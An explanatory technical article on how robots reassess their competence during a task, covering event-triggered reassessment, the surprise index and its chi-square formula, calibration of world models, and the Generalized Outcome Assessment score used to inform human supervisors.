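# How robots reassess their own competence during a task

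## Why a robot's estimate of its own competence goes out of date

Competence self-assessment is an area of robotics in which robots estimate how well they can do the tasks people give them. A robot often makes this estimate before it starts a task, using simulations or its record on earlier runs, and the people in charge use it to decide whether to assign the robot the task and how closely to supervise it. The estimate is based on the information the robot had about conditions at that time. If the surroundings, the robot or the task then changes, the estimate may no longer be accurate, and the robot needs a way to detect this and compute a new one during the task.

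*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a rescue team that sends a ground robot into a disaster area to look for survivors. A supervisor at a safe distance receives video and telemetry, and must choose between letting the robot drive itself and taking the controls. Suppose the robot predicts before it leaves that it will very probably reach its goal, and this prediction is right for the terrain it knows about. If debris then falls across the route, the supervisor still sees the original high estimate, even though the robot may now be unable to reach its goal.

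The researchers staged a small version of this in a laboratory. A wheeled robot had to follow waypoints to a goal within 100 seconds, and on the way someone put a cardboard box in front of it. The robot could stop for obstacles but not steer around them. Its forecast, high at the start, dropped to "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it past the box remotely and handed back control, after which the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the course. The team ran this ten times, with the paper's first author as the supervisor. The runs therefore show that the mechanism works on a real machine but provide little evidence of how other people would use it.

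A robot's competence, which some papers call "competency" or "proficiency", is its ability to reach a stated outcome in given conditions. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, defines it by four things: the likelihood and extent of success, the time allowed, the variations in the environment, and the standard for judging success. Without these, we can't say definitely whether a robot is competent. For example, a robot may be competent to cross a clear floor in 60 seconds but not in 30.

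Self-confidence is a robot's numerical estimate of its competence for the current task. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), a user study, participants read that a robot expected to put a coke can in a basket three times out of five (60%). Such an estimate can be wrong from the start. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) distinguish an agent's perceived competence from its actual competence and point out that much of the data behind the estimate comes from the agent's own model of the task.

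A robot predicts its future states with a world model, which is either a simulator or a learned model. A rollout is one run of the task, simulated or real, from a given starting state. The robot can compute its self-confidence by simulating several rollouts and measuring how far they meet or miss a target, such as a time limit. An operator supervises the robot and can take control. The level of autonomy is the share of control that the robot holds, from driving itself to obeying a joystick. A struggling robot with too much autonomy may be damaged and fail its mission. The operator wastes time when controlling a robot that could do more by itself.

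Israelsen and colleagues attribute the loss of competence to design assumptions. Designers cannot model everything, so they choose what to represent, and the robot's chances of success can fall sharply when a choice doesn't match reality. In the paper's running example, a self-driving doughnut truck must avoid a motorcycle gang with the help of roadside sensors. Freak weather may disrupt the sensors in a way nobody modeled. A later instruction to save fuel changes the task itself. Replacing the doughnuts with bread also changes the task, but hardly affects its difficulty.

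### Assessment before, during and after a task

A robot can assess itself before, during or after a task. Many papers call these a priori, in situ and post hoc assessment. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an imagined conversation. The operator asks whether the robot can get into a partly collapsed building, and uses the answer to decide whether to send it. During the mission, the robot reports that a door will not open, and the operator tells it to look for a hole in the wall. Back outside, the robot explains how it got in and stores what it learned. Assessment after a task also lets the robot correct its stored success rates and durations for its actions, which improves its next forecast.

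An estimate made during the task combines what has already happened with a forecast for what remains. Frasca and colleagues note that for a plain sequence of actions, the robot could simply multiply the success probabilities. If a task has three independent steps that each succeed nine times in ten, the chance of completing all three is about 0.73 at the start and 0.9 once the first two have succeeded. The correct estimate can therefore change considerably even when everything goes as predicted.

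A robot revises its estimate during a task in up to four steps. It monitors a quantity that takes little computation, such as the gap between its actual position and the position its world model predicted. A trigger, usually a threshold on that quantity, determines when the robot reassesses. To reassess, it computes its self-confidence again from its present state. It may then report the result to the operator. In the experiments of Conlon and colleagues, the robot scored the gap once a second with a measure called the surprise index, and a low enough score triggered ten new simulated rollouts from where the robot was.

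Some systems respond to a warning sign without first forecasting the outcome. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for robot arms that computes a consistency score before each short stretch of movement and hands over to a human expert after a set number of bad scores in a row. Because the controller runs no forecast before the handover, the trigger also has to serve as the judgment of competence, and each false alarm leads to an unnecessary intervention. Even when a system does run a new forecast, the rollouts will only repeat the old one if the world model still lacks the fallen debris.

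### When to reassess

Assessing competence only once, before the task starts, takes the least computation, but the estimate can go out of date if conditions change. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) tested this approach in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, using a simulated robot that delivered cargo to one of three goals on a grid with craters that damaged it and dust zones that disturbed its motion. Each version of the robot made 100 attempts. When the obstacles stayed fixed, a robot that chose its goal from a single advance assessment did as well as one that reassessed whenever its observations differed from its predictions. When the experimenters moved the obstacles at the tenth time step without informing the robot, the reassessing version made significantly more deliveries.

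The reassessing robot's advantage came partly from the experimental setup. Its world model was a copy of the environment that lacked only the unknown obstacles, which is a far better model than a real robot can expect to have. The robot could also switch to another goal, so the extra deliveries reflect both the updated estimate and the new choice of goal.

Reassessing at fixed intervals limits how out of date the estimate can get. If the robot reassesses every *T* seconds, it never relies on information older than *T* plus the computation time. The amount of computation grows with the number of rollouts multiplied by their length. In their 2024 experiments, Conlon and colleagues measured about 46 seconds for one reassessment, because each required several runs of a detailed simulator, and 0.003 seconds for one check of predictions against observations. At 46 seconds each, reassessments every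 second of a one-minute drive would take about 46 minutes of computing, much of it to confirm an answer the robot already had. The robot also could not reassess more often than about every 46 seconds without stopping to wait for the result. A longer interval requires less computation, but the robot would not account for a wall that appears just after one reassessment until the next.

In event-triggered reassessment, the robot runs a quick check often and runs the slower rollouts only when something looks wrong. Sixty checks in a minute take less than a fifth of a second in total. How stale the estimate gets depends on the trigger. The robot keeps its old estimate when a change doesn't affect the quantities it monitors, or when the task goes as expected, as in the three-step example. An oversensitive trigger uses as much computation as reassessing at a fixed interval. Thresholds in the 2024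 experiments ranged from 0, which produced a single assessment before the start, to 1, which behaved much like periodic reassessment.

On long missions where the simulator needs a lot of computation and changes are rare, the computation saved is alone a strong reason to use the event-based schedule. It is less clear whether the schedule also leads to better decisions than a well-chosen fixed interval, because the delivery experiment did not include a robot that reassessed at fixed intervals.

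### Faults, anomalies and new plans

When a robot reassesses its competence, it judges whether it can still reach the stated outcome. This differs from related jobs that robots already have software for. Fault detection checks whether a part is broken, anomaly detection checks whether something is unusual, and replanning works out what the robot should do now. In *UAV-SEAD*, a collection of 1,396 drone flight logs, Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) define faults as defects in a property of the system, anomalies as deviations in behavior, and failures as the resulting loss of function. They add that a fault need not bring the system down at once, and that many anomalies never end in failure.

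A laboratory test by Conlon and colleagues illustrates the difference between the four questions. They laid uneven sandbags along the robot's path. Every part of the robot worked, so a fault detector would have found nothing. Whether the bumpy ride counted as unusual depended on the world model. The robot's position matched its predictions closely when the model included the sandbags, and much less closely when it didn't. The path stayed passable, so the robot needed no new plan. Its competence depends on the deadline. If the sandbags add five seconds and the limit is 60, a drive that normally takes 40 seconds will still finish in time, but one that normally takes 58 will not.

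The robot with the complete model also had a better forecast than the robot without it, but was no better at crossing sandbags. An anomaly detector measures how much the world differs from a model, and that difference can be large even when the robot's ability to do the job hasn't changed.

Harmless anomalies are common enough to appear in the literature. The review *Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions* (Chirayil Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that takes a new route and arrives in about the usual time. It also argues that environmental disturbances can be anomalies without being faults, since nothing in the robot has gone wrong. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering system in a working factory that checks for foreign objects as it picks up motors, although such objects generally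 do not disrupt the operation.

Replanning is more closely tied to competence, because an estimate always refers to some plan. If a box blocks a corridor, a robot that can only follow fixed waypoints may have to end its mission, while one that can find another route may lose only a few seconds. Frasca and colleagues have the robot respond to a change by choosing among the workable plans according to their expected performance, then updating its estimate for the chosen plan. But a robot can replan without any such estimate. Norton and colleagues list a lack of progress and the passage of a fixed time among the possible triggers for replanning, and the operator can't learn from either how likely the new plan is to succeed.

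### Origins

The idea that a robot's changing self-confidence should affect who controls it is at least as old as 2010, when Roehr and Shi, in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, proposed a rule for a team of lunar robots. It uses two numbers between 0 and 1. The operator's trust, τ, is essentially the robot's past success rate on the task at a given level of autonomy, and it stays constant during a run. The robot's self-confidence, κ, changes as the run proceeds. The robot may act on its own only while

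κ > 1 − τ.

With a trust of 0.8, the robot keeps control until its self-confidence falls to 0.2, but with a trust of 0.3 it must ask for help at 0.7. For navigation, Roehr and Shi proposed lowering κ when the robot finds no path to the next waypoint or cannot follow the path it has.

They tested the rule only in simulation. Random events lowered the robot's self-confidence, and a simulated operator took about a minute to respond. One time in ten the operator failed to help, and the robot could then go back to manual mode. Because the simulation generated the drops in confidence, the trial tested the switching rule but did not show how a real robot would compute a κ reliable enough to act on.

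*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarizes a framework that splits a robot's self-confidence into five factors, each of which scores a different part of its decision-making. The factors were intended mainly for analysis before a task begins.

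## Measuring surprise: how far observations depart from predictions

To decide when to reassess, an event-triggered robot needs a score for how far its observations depart from its predictions. The surprise index converts this gap into a probability that takes the spread of the prediction into account. Distance alone is a poor score because a robot one metre from its predicted position has gone badly astray if its world model is usually accurate to within ten centimetres, but not if the model is usually accurate to within five metres.

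### The surprise index

The surprise index of an observation is the total probability, under the robot's prediction, of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. For a countable set of outcomes,

SI(e) = Σ P(e′), summed over every outcome e′ with P(e′) < P(e).

For a continuous quantity such as position, an integral replaces the sum and a probability density replaces P. The index runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that almost every alternative was less likely than what happened, so the observation is unremarkable. The observation is surprising when the value is near 0, because almost no alternative was less likely.

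Suppose a world model predicts that a robot will be 2.0 m along a corridor, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the robot is actually at 3.0 m. The density falls equally on both sides of 2.0 m, so the positions less likely than 3.0 m are those beyond 3.0 m and those short of 1.0 m. Each tail has a probability of about 0.023, so the index is about 0.046. It would have been about 0.32 at 2.5 m and about 0.003 at 3.5 m.

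Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel (2015), in *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence*, credit the surprise index to Habbema, who proposed it in 1976 in work on diagnosing combinations of diseases. They wanted to use it in Bayesian networks, which are models that link many uncertain variables. The probability of a set of observations is hard to interpret there because it shrinks as the number of variables grows. Even with a fair coin, the probability of five heads in a row is 1/32, and that of twenty is about one in a million.

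The surprise index is 0 for both sequences. All sequences of a given length are equally likely, so none is strictly less likely than the one that occurred, and every possible result gets the score for extreme surprise. The index is therefore unusable when a prediction gives every outcome the same probability. An older measure by Warren Weaver, also called the surprise index, avoids this problem. It divides the average probability of an outcome, Σp², by the probability of the outcome that occurred. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) explains that it equals 1 whenever all outcomes are equally likely. High values mean more surprise on Weaver's index but less on Habbema's, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

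Computing Habbema's index exactly can take too long, because 30 yes-or-no variables already give over a billion combinations to compare. Zagorecki and colleagues proposed sampling cases from the network, fitting a normal curve to the logarithms of their probabilities, and reading off the share of the curve below the observed case. They also point out that a low value can mean either that something rare happened or that the model is wrong, and a single reading can't show which.

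### An exact formula for normal predictions

For normally distributed (Gaussian) observations there is a short formula, which Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023) derived in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*. Take n observed quantities y with predicted mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each quantity and the correlations between them. The predicted density is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where

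d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance d is the gap between observation and prediction, measured in standard deviations after allowing for correlations. The density depends on y only through d² and falls as d² rises, so an outcome is less likely than the observed one exactly when its d² is larger. The index is therefore the probability that an outcome drawn from the model has a larger d² than the observed one.

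To find that probability, multiply the error y − μ by Σ^(−1/2). If the model is correct, this turns the error into n independent standard normal variables, and d² is the sum of their squares. Such a sum has a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. If Fₙ is the cumulative distribution function of that distribution, then

SI(y) = 1 − Fₙ(d²).

With one variable, the formula gives the two tails of the corridor example, where d² = 4. With two variables, it simplifies to exp(−d²/2). Ratheesh and colleagues compared the formula with a brute-force grid calculation for a simulated two-dimensional positioning sensor, and the results agreed well.

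Weather forecasters call the same formula the Box ordinate transform and use it to check sets of simulated forecasts against the weather that followed. Their work is useful for robots because they have studied how the formula behaves when the prediction is based on only a few simulations. Baran and Leutbecher (2025) give a correction for that case in *Fair Box ordinate transform for forecasts following a multivariate Gaussian law*.

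### One variable or several

If the robot in the corridor also has a sideways coordinate, independent of the first and exactly as predicted, the distance d² is still 4. With two variables, however, the joint index is exp(−2), or about 0.135. Taken separately, the coordinates have indices of 0.046 and 1.

Conlon and colleagues use the lowest of the separate values, which they call the model quality assessment (MQA). In this example, the MQA is below a trigger threshold of 0.05 and the joint index is above it, because only the joint index accounts for two coordinates having more ways to deviate than one. The reverse can also happen. If both coordinates are 1.9 standard deviations off, each separate index is about 0.057, so the MQA does not trigger, but the joint index is 0.027 and does.

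Correlations can make the difference between the separate and joint indices much larger. For example, a robot driving diagonally across a room may have an uncertain speed but a certain heading. If it runs fast, it will be ahead in both coordinates, so the predicted errors might have a correlation of 0.9. If the robot is instead one standard deviation ahead in one coordinate and one behind in the other, each separate index is an ordinary 0.32. But d² is 20 and the joint index is about 0.00005, because the robot has left its line. A designer who monitors only separate coordinates would miss this, unless one of them measured distance from the planned line.

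The MQA shows which variable departed from its prediction, and it needs no estimate of the correlations. It also depends heavily on which variables the designer includes. In their delivery simulation, Conlon and colleagues monitored the number of craters and dust zones within sensor range instead of the robot's position, so surprising terrain could trigger a reassessment before the robot drove into it.

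### What the index looks like when the model is correct

It is tempting to expect a good world model to keep the index near 1. In fact, a correct model with a continuous Gaussian prediction spreads it evenly between 0 and 1. Write F for the cumulative distribution function of d² under the model. For any t between 0 and 1,

P(SI ≤ t) = P(F(d²) ≥ 1 − t) = t,

because F(d²) is itself uniform when d² really comes from the distribution F. *Combining Predictive Distributions*, a 2011 paper on forecasting, traces this last fact to Rosenblatt in 1952. The index then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29.

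A threshold of 0.05 on one variable triggers on 5% of checks even when nothing is wrong. At one check per second, that is an average of three false triggers a minute. Using the lowest score among several variables raises the rate. With three independent variables, the false-trigger rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and the average MQA is 0.25. If the variables are correlated, the average can be higher, but it can't exceed 0.5.

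Conlon and colleagues measured averages far above this. When the world model had complete information about the obstacles, the mean MQA was 0.88 in simulation and 0.91 on the real robot. They took these values as a sign that the model closely matched reality. The robot did stay close to its predicted positions, but values this high also mean that the predicted spread was much wider than the actual errors.

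One likely reason is that the researchers set a minimum spread of 1 m for the predicted positions. The robot fitted a normal distribution to the positions from ten simulated rollouts, and nearly identical rollouts would otherwise have given almost no spread. With a 1 m spread, an index of 0.88 corresponds to an error of only about 15 cm. A threshold of 0.05 would not be crossed until the robot was almost 2 m off along some axis, in an arena measuring 4 m by 10 m. The wide spread suppresses false triggers, but it also hides any problem that moves the robot a smaller distance.

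### How it compares with other measures

Researchers do not agree on how to define surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions from the study of brains and behavior and sorts them into four categories. The surprise index fits the category of prediction surprise, a mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Another category measures the probability that the environment has changed, which is closer to what a robot needs to know before it reassesses its competence. However, to compute that probability, the robot needs a model of how often its environment changes and what it might change into.

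The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability or density that the model assigns to the observation. Its negative is called Shannon surprise, and the average of Shannon surprise over all outcomes is the entropy of the prediction. For the robot at 3.0 m, Shannon surprise is 2.2 if positions are in metres and 6.8 if they are in centimetres, whereas the surprise index is 0.046 in both cases. Shannon surprise has no upper limit and tends to grow as observations accumulate, so a threshold that suits ten observations won't suit a hundred. Entropy is even less useful as a trigger, because it depends only on the prediction and is the same wherever the robot is observed.

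Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, object that Shannon surprise measures rarity rather than learning. On a dartboard where every point is equally likely, each throw gets a high score even though the thrower understands the board completely. The objection also applies to Habbema's index, which is 0 for every throw. As one remedy, they discuss subtracting the most likely outcome's score from the actual outcome's. For Gaussian predictions the difference is d²/2, so it ranks observations in the same order as the surprise index.

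Bayesian surprise uses relative entropy to measure how much an observation changes the estimates of a model's parameters. Wang and colleagues note that Bayesian surprise declines as data accumulate. This is a serious drawback for triggering a reassessment. After a thousand smooth runs, for example, one skid would hardly change a robot's estimate of wheel grip, so the Bayesian surprise would be small even if the skid put the robot far from its predicted position.

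The surprise index is much closer to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a hypothesis is true. In the Gaussian case, the index equals the p-value for the hypothesis that the world model is correct. Once a designer sets a threshold for triggering a reassessment, comparing the index with that threshold is a hypothesis test, and the threshold is its false-alarm rate. The index then loses the advantage Ratheesh and colleagues see in it, that it has a meaning without a hypothesis test. Contrary to a remark in the 2023 paper by Conlon and colleagues, a high index is weak evidence for the model, because the index would also be near 1 if the predicted spread were far too wide.

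Engineers have long used a related check on Kalman filters. These filters estimate a state, such as position, by predicting it, taking a measurement, and correcting the prediction by part of the difference. This check uses the normalized innovation squared (NIS), which is d² for that difference. If the filter's assumptions hold, the NIS has a chi-square distribution, and its average equals the number of measured quantities, as *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* (2021) states. In the corridor example, the NIS is 4, but its average should be 1. The surprise index converts the same quantity to a scale from 0 to 1.

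The consistency test in *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) has both a lower and an upper limit. An average above the upper limit means that the filter is overconfident or biased, and one below the lower limit means that its stated uncertainty is too large. A trigger that fires only on a low surprise index misses the second problem. Checking for a run of surprise index values near 1 would have revealed the wide predictions in the experiments of Conlon and colleagues.

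### From single moments to whole trajectories

An index for a single moment compares one observation with the prediction for that time. A cumulative index treats all observations so far as one vector and computes their joint index. For this, the model has to supply the covariance between observations at different times as well as the spread at each time, because errors carry over from one observation to the next. If a robot started 20 cm to the left of where it believed it was, it may stay 20 cm to the left for the whole drive, and the model should not treat each reading as new evidence of a problem.

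The timing of the prediction also matters. Ratheesh and colleagues compare the realized trajectory with the one expected before the run began, whereas a Kalman filter makes each prediction from the latest corrected estimate. A robot that should travel at 0.5 m per second but is 5% slow loses 2.5 cm each second, which is rarely enough to stand out against a prediction made one second ahead. After 40 seconds, it is a metre behind the original schedule, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 m its index has dropped to 0.046. However, a single harmless delay also leaves the robot behind the original schedule, and the index then stays low at every later check until the robot makes new predictions.

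Ratheesh and colleagues tested the cumulative index on a simulated spacecraft that had to stay in a halo orbit, a looping path in the Sun–Earth system. Small errors grow quickly on such orbits. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward, and users can't easily inspect how it chooses a maneuver. Because the motion is highly nonlinear, the researchers estimated the predicted mean and covariance by propagating a small set of chosen starting states through the equations of motion.

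In their first test, the spacecraft followed the reference orbit exactly and only the sensor changed. They ran 100 simulations at each of five noise levels, with the true noise covariance set to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the model's value. When the two matched, the index averaged 0.5, as the theory predicts. It rose quickly to 1 when the sensor was better than the model assumed and went to 0 when the sensor was worse.

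The cumulative index reaches these extremes because small discrepancies add up. If sensor noise is the main source of error and its variance is 1.5 times the assumed level, ten readings of six quantities each give a d² of about 90, compared with an average of 60 for a correct model. The index for 90 is about 0.007, although few of the individual readings would look odd. This sensitivity can make the index a misleading sign of competence. The spacecraft was on its reference orbit in all 500 runs, so the low values with the noisy sensor came from an error in the sensor model, not from a failure to hold the orbit.

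In the second test, the learned controller steered the spacecraft. It received a noisy measurement and chose a change of velocity 15 times during one orbital period. The researchers again ran 100 simulations per condition, drawing the starting states from distributions with 1, 3 and 5 times the covariance used in training. In all three conditions, the spacecraft followed the reference orbit for more than two-thirds of the period. The average index was near 0.5 during that time and dropped when the spacecraft diverged. They diverged earlier when the initial uncertainty was larger.

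This is good evidence that the index tracks departures from an expected path. It is weaker evidence that the index would work as an alarm, because the study reports averages over 100 runs and two sample trajectories but no detection rates. A spacecraft flies its mission once, and on a single run the index can be anywhere between 0 and 1 when nothing is wrong. In one sample run, the index stayed above 0.8 for most of the orbit and then fell sharply as the spacecraft began to diverge, and this sudden fall was more informative than any particular level.

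The formula also takes a lot of computation because it requires the inverse of the joint covariance matrix. To keep this manageable, the researchers used only 100 evenly spaced measurements of six quantities each, which gives a 600 by 600 matrix. With standard methods, doubling the number of measurements takes about eight times as much work. The researchers warn that the calculation may be impractical for long missions or large systems, and they leave faster methods to future work.

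For linear Gaussian models, the d² of a whole sequence equals the sum of the Kalman filter's NIS values, because the joint density of the sequence is the product of the density of each observation given the earlier ones. A robot can therefore add one term per measurement instead of building the large matrix. For nonlinear motion like the spacecraft's, the sum would only be an approximation.

### Vague models, overconfident models and slow drift

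A vague world model makes the index useless as a trigger. If the standard deviation in the corridor were 5 m instead of 0.5 m, the index for the robot at 3.0 m would be 0.84, and it would fall below 0.05 only if the robot were almost 10 m from its predicted position. Designers can detect from past runs that the stated spread is wider than the real errors, because the index values bunch near 1 instead of spreading evenly.

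Some vague models pass that check. *Combining Predictive Distributions* notes that a weather forecast giving only the season's long-run frequencies is perfectly calibrated, but such a forecast gives no information specific to tomorrow. Likewise, a robot could predict its position from everywhere it has been at that point in past missions, good and bad. Its index would be uniformly distributed but would seldom react to trouble. For this reason, *Copula Calibration* (2013) describes the aim of forecasting as making the narrowest predictions that are still calibrated.

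Calibration checks on several variables at once can mislead too. Baran and Leutbecher simulated forecasts that overstated both the variances and the correlations, and the two errors largely canceled out, leaving an almost flat histogram of index values. They recommend also checking each variable and smaller groups of variables separately.

An overconfident model has the opposite effect. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the corridor robot would score below 0.05 whenever it was 20 cm off. Such overconfidence can arise simply from running too few rollouts, because the mean and spread of a small sample are uncertain and the chi-square formula ignores this. In Baran and Leutbecher's simulations with ten runs and three variables, index values from a correct model bunched heavily toward 0. Their correction, for n runs and p variables with n greater than p, is

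SI = 1 − F₍p, n−p₎[ n(n − p) d² / (p(n² − 1)) ],

where F₍p, n−p₎ is the cumulative F distribution and d² uses the sample mean and covariance. For one variable and ten runs, an observation two estimated standard deviations away has a corrected index of about 0.089 instead of 0.046, so a threshold of 0.05 should not fire. Without the correction, that threshold fires on about 9% of checks under a correct model instead of 5%. A robot that bases its predictions on ten rollouts would benefit from this correction, which adds almost no computation. A fixed minimum spread also prevents false triggers, but it does so by making the model vague.

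Slow drift is harder to catch because no single observation is unusual. Suppose a robot's errors should be independent from one check to the next, but it is one standard deviation to the left of its predicted position for 20 checks in a row. The index for each check is 0.32. The cumulative index is also unremarkable at 0.46, because the total d² is 20, exactly the average for 20 observations. Both indexes miss the drift because squaring the errors removes their direction. The average of the 20 errors keeps it, and is about 4.5 times its own standard deviation from zero, which has a probability below one in 100,000.

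A somewhat larger drift does show up in the cumulative index. If each reading is off by 1.5 standard deviations, each separate index is 0.13, but the cumulative index after 20 checks is about 0.001. A long history can also hide a sudden event, however. If 99 ordinary checks precede one reading that is four standard deviations off, the single-moment index for that reading is about 0.00006, while the cumulative index is around 0.14. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes a compromise that averages the NIS over a window of recent measurements, so older ones drop out. This method still squares the errors, so it misses the one-sided drift.

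A robot can catch that drift only if it keeps the sign of each error and looks at the order of the values. This works because, as *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) states, a correct model gives values that are independent over time as well as uniform. Each value is the one-sided probability of an observation below the actual one, so it distinguishes left from right. If left counts as negative, the drifting robot would get 0.16 at every check, and 20 such values in a row are strong evidence against the model. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test can add up these signed errors as they arrive.

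## Reassessing the mission outcome when a surprise threshold is crossed

A low surprise index means that a robot's observations don't match its predictions, but it doesn't show whether the robot can still reach its goal in time. Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA), which Conlon and colleagues introduced in 2023 and extended in 2024, uses the index only to decide when to make a new forecast. To make this forecast, the robot simulates the rest of its task and scores the simulated results against a target.

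### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm needs a world model, a task, a target for each outcome that matters to the operator, a list of variables to monitor, and a trigger threshold δ. Before the task starts, the robot does four things:

1. It simulates the task several times in the world model from its starting state.
2. It stores the predicted distribution of its state at every time step.
3. It computes its self-confidence from the simulated outcomes.
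4. It reports the result to the operator.

At each time step during the task, it continues as follows:

5. It observes its actual state.
6. It retrieves the stored prediction for that moment.
7. It computes the surprise index of each monitored variable and keeps the lowest value, the model quality assessment (MQA).
8. If the MQA is above δ, it goes on to the next time step.
9. Otherwise, it simulates the rest of the task from its present state and replaces the stored predictions.
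10. It computes its self-confidence again and reports it.

The robot uses each set of simulations both to forecast the mission outcome and to check for surprises. In the 2024 experiments, ten rollouts produced ten finishing times for the forecast and ten predicted positions for every second of the drive. The robot used those positions for surprise checks until the next reassessment. Each check is quick because it only compares one observation with stored numbers.

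Because the new predictions start from the robot's actual position, a single delay doesn't trigger a reassessment at every later check. A lasting disturbance can trigger repeated reassessments if the world model doesn't include it. Suppose a robot should travel at 0.5 m per second but loose gravel slows it to half that speed, and its predicted positions have a standard deviation of 1 m. With a threshold of 0.05, the trigger fires after about 8 seconds, when the robot is 2 m behind. The new rollouts account for the time already lost but assume full speed from then on, so they miss any further delay and the trigger fires again 8 seconds later.

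None of the ten steps changes the world model. In the experiments, separate software changed it by adding a simulated object whenever the robot's camera detected an obstacle. The robot's perception therefore limits how accurate the new forecast can be. Conlon and colleagues point out that a concrete block and a cardboard box may be the same size, but a robot can drive over the box more easily.

### From rollouts to a score

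The forecast in steps 3 and 10 is the Generalized Outcome Assessment (GOA). To compute it, the robot ranks the possible outcomes so that a higher rank z is better for the operator. If P(z) is the share of rollouts with rank z, and z* is the lowest acceptable rank, then

U = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), summed over every z ≥ z*,

L = Σ (z* − z) P(z), summed over every z < z*,

GOA = U / (U + L).

U grows with how often the rollouts meet the target and by what margin, and L grows with how often they miss it and by what margin. The score is 0 when every rollout misses the target and 1 when none does.

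Suppose the target is to finish within 60 seconds, and six of ten rollouts take 50 seconds and the other four take 70. With one rank per second, 50 seconds is ten ranks above the target and 70 seconds is ten ranks below it. U is then (10 + 1) × 0.6 = 6.6, L is 10 × 0.4 = 4, and the score is 6.6/10.6, or about 0.62. In the 2024 study, a score between 0.6 and 0.75 produced the report "good confidence".

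Without the extra 1 in U, a rollout that lands exactly on the target would get no credit. The 1 also makes the score depend on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. If each rank covers ten seconds, the same ten rollouts are only one rank above or below the target, and the score rises to 0.75, on the border of "very good confidence".

In this example, comparing only the average finishing time of 58 seconds with the limit would hide the fact that four rollouts in ten are late. Israelsen and colleagues chose the ratio of U to L for this reason. They borrowed it from finance, where analysts use it to weigh an investment's gains against its losses relative to a minimum return. Their original version scored the total reward that the robot's planner collects. In 2025, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues objected in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* that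 an operator would have to understand the planner's reward function to set a target for it. The generalized version lets the operator set the target in familiar terms, such as seconds or battery level.

The score depends on how early or late the rollouts finish, so it is not a probability of success, although the two are close in this example. If the robot loses five seconds on the way and reassesses, the rollouts finish at 55 and 75 seconds, and six in ten still meet the limit. But the score drops from 0.62 to 0.375, which is "bad confidence", because the successful rollouts have less time to spare and the late ones are later. If nine rollouts take 50 seconds and one takes 159, the score is a neutral 0.5 despite a success rate of 90%.

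Taking margins into account makes sense when being very late is much worse than being slightly late. If only meeting the deadline matters, the share of successful rollouts is a better forecast. Israelsen and colleagues recommend a version of the measure that ignores margins when a task can only succeed or fail. They also warn that very different forecasts can get the same score. For example, frequent small gains with a rare large loss can score the same as frequent small losses with a rare large gain.

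Scores from only ten rollouts also vary a lot by chance. If each rollout in the example has a 60% chance of taking 50 seconds, a new set of ten would produce the label "good" only about 47% of the time. It would produce "fair" about 31% of the time and "very good" about 17%, with no change in the robot or its surroundings. An operator who sees the label move by one step after a reassessment can't tell whether the robot's prospects have changed. More rollouts would reduce the variation, but each one makes the reassessment slower.

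### A missing logarithm

The 2024 paper by Conlon and colleagues prints a different formula for the score:

GOA = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/L)).

U and L can't be negative, so this expression can't fall below 0.5, and a robot whose rollouts all failed would still report "fair confidence". But the researchers describe confidence of essentially zero after a robot met a wall, and their demonstration robot reported "very bad confidence", a label for scores under 0.25. The formula as printed can't have produced these results.

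The formula is probably missing a logarithm. If ln(U/L) replaces U/L, it simplifies to U/(U + L), the version in the example above. The paper also describes the quantity in the exponent as ranging from negative to positive infinity, which is true of the logarithm but not of the ratio. Israelsen and colleagues include the logarithm in their formula. The 2025 aircraft paper extends the group's 2022 work on the same measure and gives the score as (U − L)/(U + L), which is U/(U + L) rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

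For the ten rollouts in the example, the printed formula gives 0.84 instead of 0.62, so an operator would read "very good confidence". Anyone implementing the method should use U/(U + L) or its stretched form.

An earlier user study, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), contains a similar error. Its printed formula can't produce a score below 0, although the labels "bad" and "very bad" require negative scores. The labels also differ between papers. On the scale from −1 to 1, the ten rollouts score just under 0.25, which is "fair" in the 2022 study and "good" in the aircraft paper.

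### Deliveries on a changing map

Conlon and colleagues first tested the algorithm in the 2023 delivery simulation, in which a robot chose among three goals on a 50-by-50 grid. They trained its driving policies without craters or dust zones, so the robot never learned to steer around them. Its main protection was to choose a goal with a safer route. It picked the goal with the highest self-confidence, breaking ties by choosing the closest.

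The robot could detect craters and dust zones up to ten squares away. It reassessed all three goals if the surprise index for the number of craters or the number of dust zones in range fell below 0.05.

In 100 attempts per condition, this robot did better than one that made a single assessment in advance, but only when the map changed. This is expected, since the first forecast on a fixed map already included every obstacle. On the fixed map, both robots that assessed the goals made significantly more deliveries than one that picked a goal at random.

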